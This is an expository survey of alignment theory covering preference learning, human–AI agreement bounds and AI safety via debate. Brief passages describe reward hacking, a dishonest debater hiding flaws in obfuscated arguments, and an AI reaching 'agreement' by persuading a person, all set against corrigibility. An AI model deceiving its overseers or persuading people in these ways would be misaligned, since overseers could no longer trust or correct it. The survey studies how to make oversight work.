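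For example, suppose a model can either answer directly or stop to check and correct its work (backtrack). On nine questions out of ten, backtracking only makes the answer longer, which lowers its value by 0.1. On the tenth, it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, which raises the value by 5. Backtracking then wins only 10% of the comparisons, even though it raises the total value over the ten questions by 4.1.

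Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem with 50 maths and reasoning questions. For each question, they paired a correct answer that backtracks with a correct answer that doesn't, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as the judge. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human judges might choose differently, but the direct answer is a reasonable choice on any single question, since both answers are correct and it is shorter. The benefit of backtracking appears only on questions where a direct answer would have been wrong.

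### Can people say how much they care?

Noise in a judge's choices can supply the missing intensity if it follows the Bradley–Terry model, because the frequency of each choice then reveals the size of the gap. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always reject both an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, so the two flaws would look equally serious. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so this frequency can't be measured. Zhao and colleagues add that the result depends on the exact form of the noise. If people choose each option with probability proportional to its utility, rather than to an exponential of its utility, the loss can still be on the order of m.

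The alternative is to ask for numbers, but an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1, people use the same scale differently, and many find it hard to put a number on an answer at all. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask judges how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Five people gave more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

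In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so judges could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the amounts judges would pay selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. Results were more mixed in ordinary chatbot training, where both methods favoured the preferred answer about 51% of the time on new examples. Training on amounts did better when examples were weighted by those amounts (57% against 53%), but worse on questions of style (56% against 67%).

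The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same. To make the judges comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each judge's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This removes differences in how people use money as a scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. That is harmless for their purpose, which is to serve a single developer's preferences, but a developer trying to tell the two populations of chatbot users apart would need to know how much each user cares.

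A simpler compromise is to ask whether a preference is slight, moderate or strong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these graded answers. It finds that the model has to learn the boundaries between grades together with the scores, because adding the boundaries afterwards captures the grades poorly. Grades show that one preference is stronger than another, but not how many times stronger.

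### Consistent mistakes in some contexts

Judges can also mislead a learner about which option is better. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models this with a share α of hard contexts. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in the hard contexts. A learner who acts as if it were in the wrong world loses γ on average. In hard contexts, answers lean away from an even split by ε. Elsewhere they are coin tosses. Gaikwad proves that, for any learner, the expected loss after n questions in at least one of the worlds is at least

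(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

Here κ measures how much an answer in a hard context reveals about which world is real, and it is about 8ε² when ε is small. With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the loss is 0.11γ after 1,000 questions and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. The bound approaches zero as answers accumulate, so it does not rule out the loss disappearing.

Gaikwad then adds a calibration oracle, which flags every hard context. The questioner skips unflagged contexts, asks about the flagged ones, and eventually follows the majority of the answers. This reduces the loss to η with about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries, using the natural logarithm. In the example, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes about 23,000 queries, while the lower bound is about 4,000. The 23,000 includes every context the questioner draws, but only about 230 of them are flagged and need an answer from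 a person, so the oracle's main benefit is saving people's time.

The proofs of both results assume that answers lean towards one action in one world and towards the other action in the other world, so every answer helps to tell the worlds apart. Under Gaikwad's definition of the feedback, however, answers favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. If ε = 0.1 and A is better, people choose A 60% of the time. If B is better, they choose B only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. The answers look the same in both worlds, so no number of them can distinguish the two. Flagging the hard contexts doesn't help unless the flag also shows whether people are usually wrong there.

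*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much loss bias can cause when the total amount of bias is limited. A system learns over K rounds from M sources, such as annotators and automated judges. Each source's choice probabilities differ from an ideal judge's by at most ω in total over all the rounds. The lowest total loss that any method can guarantee is on the order of √(K/M) + ω. If K = 10,000 and ω = 50, this loss is 150 with one source and 60 with a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no number of sources brings it below 50. A method that treats every answer as unbiased can lose on the order of ω√K, or 5,000. If people keep making the same mistakes, ω grows in proportion to K, so the average loss per round never falls to zero.

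### Could anyone build a calibration oracle?

Gaikwad suggests training a classifier on a small set of audited contexts, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 1% of contexts are hard (α = 1%), and the classifier catches 90% of them but flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged contexts are then hard. The rest give random answers that dilute the majority, so the questioner needs about 9,700 answers instead of 230. Gaikwad's bound for an imperfect oracle accounts for the hard contexts it misses but not for this dilution.

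Arranging the audit may be harder than building the classifier. The auditors have to know the right answer where ordinary judges go wrong, and they have to check 10,000 randomly chosen contexts to find about 100 hard ones. Such an audit is realistic for known weaknesses. For example, a developer can have doctors check a sample of medical answers and flag the topics on which lay judges often disagree with them. But the audit will miss any mistake that the auditors share with the judges.

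Asking a different question sometimes avoids the mistake. A judge who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and a confident falsehood can distort that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method that simulates what happens after the user receives the advice and then collects the feedback. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. AI systems provided the feedback in this comparison, and the method depends on an accurate simulation.

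### Different values, same behaviour

An audit needs someone who knows the right answer, but the only evidence of a person's own values may be what they say and do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns. One is a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to the person. The other is a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases.

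Suppose Alice has chosen crisps over fruit on each of the last 100 evenings, and an assistant has to decide which to serve her. All of these explanations fit what she has done:

| Alice's values | How she chooses | Her loss if the assistant serves crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps 1, fruit 0 | Takes what she values more | 0 |
| Fruit 1, crisps 0 | Gives in to temptation in the evening | 1 |
| Fruit 1, crisps 0 | Always takes what she values less | 1 |
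| Crisps 0, fruit 0 | Takes crisps, whatever she values | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values fit any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. Data from another hundred evenings therefore wouldn't reveal Alice's values, and neither would knowing exactly what she would do in every possible situation. If the assistant chooses between fruit and crisps by tossing a coin, its expected loss is 0.5 whichever she values, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected loss. In general, whatever an AI system does, there are some values for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

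When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that program produces absurd explanations that are close to the minimum length. For example, Alice might value nothing and simply act this way, or she might value doing exactly what she does in every situation.

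A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If, for example, an absurd explanation added 100 bits to the program for the behaviour and a realistic one added 10,000, the rule would favour the absurd one by a factor of 2^9,900. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are longer. Their reasons are that people disagree about what is rational, even within one culture, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer people's values from their behaviour.

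Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't reliably separate their values from the exact opposite either. Someone who pursues their values behaves identically to someone who has the opposite values and works against them. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner, and which is slightly shorter depends on the programming language.

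### What assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about what people value or how well they pursue it, which observation alone can't supply. The most common is noisy rationality, which underlies the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people usually choose what is better for them and make larger mistakes less often. This rules out the possibility that Alice always takes what she values less, but it also means that her regular lapses count as evidence that she values crisps.

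Other researchers therefore build in specific biases. Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's values together with biases such as short-sighted planning and a pull towards immediate rewards. If Alice buys fruit every Sunday but eats crisps every night, such a model can infer that she values fruit more, though only because it assumes that temptation distorts immediate choices more than choices made in advance. Resource-rational models treat some apparent mistakes as sensible ways to save mental effort. A third approach starts from noisy rationality and learns from data how people depart from it. Any of these approaches can go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of someone's values can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

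People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. An AI system could learn many of these assumptions from what people write about temptation and regret. But saying "I wish I'd had the fruit" is also behaviour, and a system that gives the remark more weight than what the person ate is assuming that people are more reliable in hindsight. That assumption seems reasonable for snacks, but it is less safe when people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, which Armstrong and Mindermann note can happen.

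### More answers, different questions or added assumptions

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Independent random slips | More answers |
| Weak but correct hints in rare contexts | More answers, preferably about those contexts |
| Unequal stakes, with one comparison per person | Different questions, about strength of preference or several to the same person |
| Judges who are usually wrong in some contexts | Different questions, put to specialists or asked once the outcome is known |
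| Unknown flaws in how people pursue their values | Added assumptions about how people choose |

Other kinds of questions often require assumptions too. Alice's willingness to pay shows how much she cares about one answer compared with another, but comparing her $5 with Bob's $5 requires a judgment about what money is worth to each of them.

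## How many bits must a human and an AI exchange to agree on what matters?

The bounds so far assume that people have all the information and a questioner must get it from them. But an AI system may also have information that people lack. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical model trained on data from far more patients than any doctor has seen, while the doctor can observe how a particular patient reacts to touch. Neither should simply defer to the other, so they have to exchange messages until they agree.

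### Agreeing without sharing everything

Suppose Alice and Bob are perfect Bayesians: they start with probabilities for every possible state of the world (a prior) and update them correctly on new evidence. They have the same prior but have seen different evidence. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

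Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long Alice and Bob must talk before they agree. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that the conversation can be short. Aaronson had started from the conjecture that it might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest, rational people still disagree. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring the estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, regardless of the number of possible states.

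In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to average 90%. Bob now has her estimate as well as his own evidence, and if she expected that evidence to bring his estimate below 90% on average, she should already have lowered her own.

Each new estimate equals the previous one on average, and any difference reflects extra evidence. If the new estimate differs from the previous one by more than ε with probability at least δ, the expected squared error falls by at least δε². That error starts at 1/4 or less, so this can happen at most 1/(4δε²) times, which is 500 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Aaronson shows that the order of growth stays the same if each message is a two-bit summary of the estimate.

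By contrast, if Alice and Bob each hold n bits, they need to exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a typical function of both. Agreeing on an estimate takes fewer bits because the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose each tosses a coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although a single bit from Alice would tell Bob the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists an open question about when the agreed estimate is also approximately correct.

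It is also unclear how many bits agreement requires. Aaronson gives cases where announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² bits, but the only lower bound he could prove for all protocols is on the order of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the first figure is about 10,000 bits and the second is about 7.

### Many agents and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, builds a model of AI alignment on Aaronson's result. N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective scores each of D possible states between 0 and 1. The agents know different things about the actual state and may start from different priors. They succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. In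 the basic version, the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors. Nayebi argues that anything hard under these conditions can only be harder in practice.

The upper bound is O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages. For each objective, the agents first exchange O(N²D) messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the second term. That term has high powers because of the pessimistic assumptions that the agents pass messages around a ring and divide the permitted failure probability δ among all pairs and all objectives. Nayebi also uses a form of Aaronson's bound with δ² in the denominator, where Aaronson's own summary has δ. With δ, the same steps give M²N⁵/(δε²). For 100 agents, one objective, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the second term from 4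 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^15, ignoring constants.

However, messages can't resolve every difference between priors. Suppose Alice starts out 90% confident that a plan is safe and Bob starts out 10% confident, but neither has any evidence. Neither can tell the other anything about the plan, so neither has a Bayesian reason to change their estimate. The upper bound can apply only where the agents have enough private information for a common prior to emerge.

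### Six bits for two people

Nayebi's general lower bound is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits. The proof in an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), uses objectives that depend on the sum of the agents' private numbers.

A counting argument with two people shows where log(1/ε) comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number between 0 and 1, and they want to agree on the total to within 0.01 with probability 95%. In all the cases that lead to the same exchange of messages, Alice has the same information about Bob's number, so her expected total is her own number plus a constant. Similarly, Bob's expected total is his number plus another constant. For any given value of Bob's number, they therefore agree only if Alice's number lies in a certain interval of width 0.02.

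One exchange can therefore lead to agreement in at most 2% of all cases. To cover 95%, Alice and Bob need at least 48 different exchanges, and so at least six bits. Fourteen bits are enough, because each of them can send the first seven binary digits of their number. In general, they need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits.

With M objectives, the human and AI must exchange M times as many bits as for one objective if each depends on its own private numbers, as in Nayebi's proof. An answer about one objective then gives no information about any other.

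### A hundred people and a hub

The factor N² comes from counting the bits for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of agents separately. But one message can serve many pairs, so the total can be less than the sum over pairs.

Suppose 100 people each hold a random number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the total to within 0.01. One person acts as a hub, and the other 99 each send the hub their number, rounded to 15 binary digits. The hub adds the numbers and sends each person the total in 15 bits. Rounding puts each person's estimate off by at most about 0.003, so all 100 people agree. This takes 2,970 bits, whereas N² log₂(1/ε) gives about 66,000 for N = 100 and ε = 0.01.

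A lower bound written with Ω leaves out a constant factor, so this one example doesn't contradict it, but the growth in the hub method's bit count as N increases does. In general, the method takes about 2N log₂(2N/ε) bits. With 10,000 people it takes about 420,000 bits, 140 times as many as before, while N² log₂(1/ε) grows by a factor of 10,000 to 664 million.

The count for Alice and Bob can be extended to all 100 people in the sum example. For a given exchange and a given value of one person's number, each of the other 99 numbers must lie in an interval of width 0.02. All 100 people therefore need at least 559 bits to agree with probability 95%. The sum example thus supports a lower bound proportional to N, not N².

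Nayebi's objectives have to lie between 0 and 1, so strictly the total should be divided by 100. If the tolerance stays at 0.01, the 100 people then need no messages, since everyone's expectation starts between 0.495 and 0.505. If the tolerance is also divided by 100, the problem is the same as before and the hub still solves it with 2,970 bits.

The N² would return if every agent had to send their number separately to each of the others. The 2026 paper doesn't require this. It states the bound for any protocol and lets agents broadcast their messages, so agreeing on a sum takes even fewer bits. Nayebi still gave the bounds with N² in a talk in June 2026. Some other objective might require N² bits, but the sum example doesn't show that.

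Checking every pair is also unnecessary. If 99 people are each within 0.005 of the hub's estimate, any two of them are within 0.01 of each other, so checking 99 pairs is enough to establish agreement among all 4,950.

### When the number of states matters

Nayebi proves stronger lower bounds for narrower classes of protocol. Two of these bounds depend on the prior distance ν. For a pair of agents, ν is the sum over all states of the differences between their initial probabilities.

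| Lower bound | Protocols it covers |
|---|---|
| Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits | All |
| Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits | Those that leave agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were |
| Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits | Those that first establish a common prior by a specified method, with each bit changing the likelihood of a message by at most a constant factor |
| At least on the order of e^D samples | Those in which agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling |

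The second bound is hardly stronger than the first, because the theorem takes ν to be at most 1. The third can be very large. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion possible states, so with ν = 0.1 the term Dν is about 100 million, even for two agents and one objective. This bound also requires the agents' initial information to link all the states in a chain that breaks if any link is removed.

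The bits required by the third bound come from reconciling priors. If the agents have a common prior, ν is zero and the term with D disappears, which fits Aaronson's finding that the number of states doesn't affect how many bits are needed. The bound doesn't rule out protocols that reach agreement some other way.

The fourth bound concerns the number of samples a protocol needs. If two agents' priors differ by a small amount ν, a sampling protocol may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. Nayebi then constructs priors that differ by only about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

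But such a small difference in probability hardly affects anyone's expected score. Suppose Alice thinks a disastrous state has a probability of one in a million, and Bob thinks it is impossible. For any objective with scores between 0 and 1, their expected scores differ by at most one in a million, so they already agree to within 0.01 without further evidence. The example shows that parties can agree closely on expected scores while disagreeing about whether a rare disaster is possible. This kind of protocol requires the sampling, but the example doesn't show that agreement itself requires much communication.

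Nayebi concludes from these bounds that reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores in ways its designers didn't want, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The bound for sampling supports part of this, since any practical number of samples will miss some rare states, but it doesn't establish whether a trained system will find and exploit them. Either way, Nayebi's advice is that developers should identify the states where mistakes would be most dangerous and set separate tolerances for them, rather than trying to cover everything evenly.

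### Parties who are not perfect Bayesians

No person or AI system can update a probability for every possible state. Nayebi analyses a protocol for agents with limited computing power that makes their conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. Even with two agents, one objective, a common prior and tolerances of ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is about 10^(10^13) basic operations. This is an upper bound for one protocol, however, and in cake cutting such bounds have been far above what the task requires.

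Collina and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring less of the parties. Each day, a doctor and a model take turns predicting the outcome of a new case, and both learn the true outcome at the end. Their predictions only have to satisfy a form of calibration. For example, on the days when the doctor has just predicted 50% and the model then predicts 70%, the event should happen 70% of the time. Neither party has to take the rest of the conversation into account. An efficient procedure can convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets this condition, whoever it is paired with.

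If both parties are calibrated, then over enough days they agree to within ε in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 rounds, the same order as Aaronson's bound for perfect Bayesians. The longer a conversation lasts, the more accurate its final prediction is guaranteed to be, though the worst case could be tedious for a doctor.

Predicting d quantities at once multiplies the limit by d, so 20 quantities take up to 40,000 rounds. But the doctor may only need to choose a treatment. If the two parties name the treatment they think best instead of announcing numbers, 1/(εδ) rounds are enough, however many quantities the choice depends on. In the example, that is 200 rounds. The parties stop when each thinks the other's suggestion is within ε of the best. Collina and colleagues measure progress by the value of the suggested treatment,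 which rises by an amount proportional to ε while the parties disagree, whereas squared error falls only in proportion to ε².

The method also extends to more than two parties. One party must be calibrated with respect to each of the others, who need to be calibrated only with respect to that party. No party has to speak more often than before, so the total number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parties, as it does with a hub.

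These guarantees suit medical predictions better than moral questions. A doctor eventually finds out whether the patient recovered and can use that to become calibrated. When people and an AI system discuss whether a policy is fair, no later outcome shows who was right. The model also suggests a treatment based on the doctor's utility function, so the protocol settles disagreements about facts between parties who already share a goal.

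### When one party makes finer distinctions

In all these models, the parties describe the world in the same terms. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies agents that form different categories because they have different amounts of memory.

Suppose an AI system sorts situations into five kinds that call for different actions, while a person distinguishes only two. One of the person's categories must include at least three of the AI system's kinds. A one-bit message can distinguish only two of them, so whatever the code, the person will sometimes treat situations alike that the AI system would handle differently. With two bits per step, the message can distinguish four kinds within each of the person's categories, which is enough if one category contains three kinds and the other contains two.

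If situations of every kind are equally common, Nixon's general threshold is the logarithm of the number of the sender's categories minus the logarithm of the number of the receiver's. In one example, an agent with 16 units of memory distinguishes 781 kinds of history and an agent with one unit distinguishes 289, so the threshold is about 1.4 bits per step. The threshold can be lower when some situations are much more common than others, and in Nixon's experiments it was up to 19 times lower than the value calculated from the number of categories.

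The theorem covers only cases in which one agent's categories subdivide the other's. People from two cultures may draw the line between frankness and rudeness in different places, so that neither set of categories subdivides the other. Nixon presents the consequences for human oversight of AI as qualitative implications, except where they follow directly from a theorem.

### From agreement to values

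In Nayebi's model, the parties agree on the expected scores of given objectives. Each agent can work out the score of any fully described state but doesn't know which state is real. If two people know all the facts about a lie and still disagree about whether it was wrong, they have different scoring functions, so the model as it stands doesn't describe their disagreement.

One way to include values is to make them part of the state. A state would then specify what Alice wants as well as what the world is like, and Alice would have private information about what she wants. An AI system could come to agree with her about the expected score by learning about her wishes. But the success condition requires only agreement, so it would also be met if the system persuaded Alice to accept its own estimate, or if neither learned anything, as with the two coins.

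Nayebi's lower bound for M objectives relies on each objective having its own private information. In the extreme case, every state has a separate objective, so M is as large as D, which is usually exponential in the number of facts that describe a state. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

Agreement takes fewer bits if human values are correlated. Suppose 1,000 objectives are weighted averages of the same ten quantities, with known weights. Two people who agree to within 0.01 on each of the ten then agree to within 0.01 on all 1,000. If each quantity is a sum like Alice and Bob's, this takes 140 bits, whereas 1,000 unrelated sums would take 14,000 by the same method. Human values clearly are correlated to some extent, since someone who objects to cruelty to dogs probably objects to cruelty to horses too. An AI system that has learned such patterns from human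 writing needs to ask even less.

Nayebi's theorem is compatible with this reply, and Nayebi recommends compressing objectives. The disagreement is over how far objectives can be compressed without losing something people care about. The theorem can't resolve this because it assumes objectives that have nothing in common.

Nayebi proposes aiming for a small set of objectives that almost everyone can accept. The main candidate is corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system doesn't resist correction or shutdown. A follow-up paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides corrigibility into five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the rest of the world, and doing the assigned task. The order prevents the system from trading safety for better performance on the task.

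Five objectives keep M small, but each objective can still depend on a very large number of states. For example, whether a change to a computer system disables its off switch may depend on details that nobody has checked. To judge whether an action has little impact, the parties must first agree on which effects count, and this may bring back many of the values the short list leaves out.

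## Can AI systems that argue before a judge reduce the human judgments needed?

A person can sometimes settle a question with a single judgment if someone else has worked out which judgment to ask for. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to work this out. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner.

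Suppose two AI systems, an advocate and a critic, debate where someone should go on holiday. The advocate proposes Alaska, and the critic replies that Bali would be better. The advocate objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about beaches, the weather or hundreds of other destinations.

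Confirming a person's favourite among ten destinations takes nine comparisons without a critic, but only one with a critic that knows the person's tastes. The advocate names a destination as the favourite, the critic names an alternative, and the person compares the two. If any destination were better than the advocate's, the critic could win by naming it, so if the critic's alternative loses, the advocate's choice is the favourite. One comparison is enough however many destinations there are.

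All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as a claim to test in each setting.

### Counting only the judge's questions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on the human-judgment oracle that many of the earlier bounds assume. The debaters and the judge may all query this oracle, but only the judge's queries take human time, because a person has to answer them. When a debater queries it, the AI system predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned in training.

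The first example is a long legal contract, in which even a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. If an AI system drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, a person who checks it directly has to make 10,000 judgments. In a debate, the advocate defends every clause, the critic points to one it considers faulty, and a person judges only that clause, so a contract ten times as long still takes one judgment.

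Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate works for any question people could settle by following a procedure with a polynomial number of steps, some of which require human judgment. The number of human judgments needed in the debate stays constant however long the procedure is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little work and the honest debater does little more than carry out the procedure once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

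Because people disagree, the paper also covers an oracle with random answers. In its example, the advocate reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw. It must predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the advocate wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings is on the order of K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final conclusion.

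Even a constant number of ratings can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it checks the prediction to within about 0.2 percentage points. Tighter constants would lower this figure, but K can also be on the order of T for a procedure with T steps. The method saves human judgments only if K is well below √T.

### Checking one step in a million

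*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge can read, from the facts of the case and the debaters' statements, and still reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The measure does not limit how much the debaters write.

The main technique is cross-examination, in which one debater, the advocate, writes out a whole computation and the other, the critic, points to one faulty step. Suppose answering a question takes a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The advocate writes down the output of every gate. The critic then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and the gate's two inputs and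 stated output, 23 bits in total, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

If the advocate's answer is wrong, the record must contain a wrong gate, because correct steps would have led to the right answer. (If the record contradicts the advocate's answer, the critic points to the last gate.) If the answer is right and the advocate recorded every step correctly, no accusation can succeed. In general, the judge reads log2(number of gates) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates adds only one bit.

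Most of those bits specify where the judge should look. In a contract with 10,000 clauses, 14 bits are enough to identify the disputed clause, and the judge's effort goes mainly into reading it. Debate query complexity therefore measures how much the judge has to look at, but not how long the judge has to think.

Debates can't do much better when any single fact might decide the answer. A judge who reads 19 bits follows a decision tree with at most 2^19 − 1 = 524,287 nodes, each of which reads one bit. If the question depends on a million facts, at least one of them appears nowhere in the tree. When that fact alone decides the answer, the debaters' statements don't help, because the dishonest debater can write exactly what an honest one would have written if the fact had been different. The judge therefore needs at least 20 bits for a million facts, and at least log2(n) bits for n facts.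 Judges who choose at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still need 17 bits for a million facts.

A much higher bound would be hard to prove. Any problem with a small circuit also has a debate in which the judge reads few bits, so a problem that required the judge to read log2(n) + 6 bits would also need a circuit with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for circuits of explicit problems is about 5n gates.

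### What a few bits can decide

Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate can in principle decide very hard questions. Suppose the advocate claims that there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion, and has to say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong figure, the advocate splits it again, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

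Arguments of this kind allow debate to decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The judge in such a debate may still have to process a long transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by applying cross-examination to the judge's calculation. One debater writes out every step the judge would have made, and the other points to an error in it. If the question has 1,000 bits of input and judging it takes 1,000³ steps, the judge reads only about 33 bits.

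Conversely, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can look at only polynomially many places, so the debate never needs more than polynomial length. O(log n) bits are therefore enough for exactly the questions that efficient debate can decide. This class is called PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" means the judge may also use a polynomial-size table prepared in advance for each input length.

### When nobody can find the flaw

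These results on bits assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an equally capable opponent can't find in a reasonable time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) described a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to know where the flaw is. In its example, a claim in social science counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the advocate says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the advocate is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a paper the advocate is wrong about.

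If the advocate says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one error overturns the conclusion, and the critic's chance falls to one in 50. The protocol forbids such fragile arguments, and the advocate loses at once if the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Fractional block sensitivity (ρ) measures this fragility. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If errors have reversed the conclusion, a critic that picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. When a conclusion requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, as in a proof where every step matters, ρ is 99.

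A person may not be able to judge directly the claim that a paper is correct, so the advocate can divide it into 99 smaller claims, then divide each of those in the same way. After five levels, the tree has 99^5 end points, or about 9.5 billion. The critic follows one path down, and a person judges the end point. If the original claim is false and ρ is 4 at every level, the path leads to a false end point with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate 1,024 times exposes a false claim with about 63% probability, and 4,700 repetitions raise this to 99%.

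| Method | Human judgments | Work for the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every end point | 9.5 billion | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | On the order of 9.5 billion steps |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, with a 99% chance of exposing a false claim | About 4,700 | About 2.3 million sub-claims to answer |

The last row assumes that the advocate can answer any sub-claim without exploring the tree below it. Under that assumption, an honest advocate wins every time, whatever the critic does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same kind of problem, guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions.

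### Why ρ^d queries are necessary

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can obtain judgments but can't use any knowledge of how people arrive at them. The proof combines the critic and the judge into a single honest checker that has access to the whole tree and makes m queries. However the checker chooses its queries, there is some set of end points that would overturn the conclusion if their answers were reversed, but the probability that it queries any of them is at most m/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. If it queries none of them, it can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. To be right 90% of the time both when the claim is true and when it is false, the checker needs at least 0.8ρ^d queries. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 820.

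This is compatible with the single human judgment in the table. The lower bound counts the critic's consultations of the oracle as well as the judge's, so it applies to the total of predicted and actual judgments. Doubly-efficient debate replaces almost all the actual judgments with predictions.

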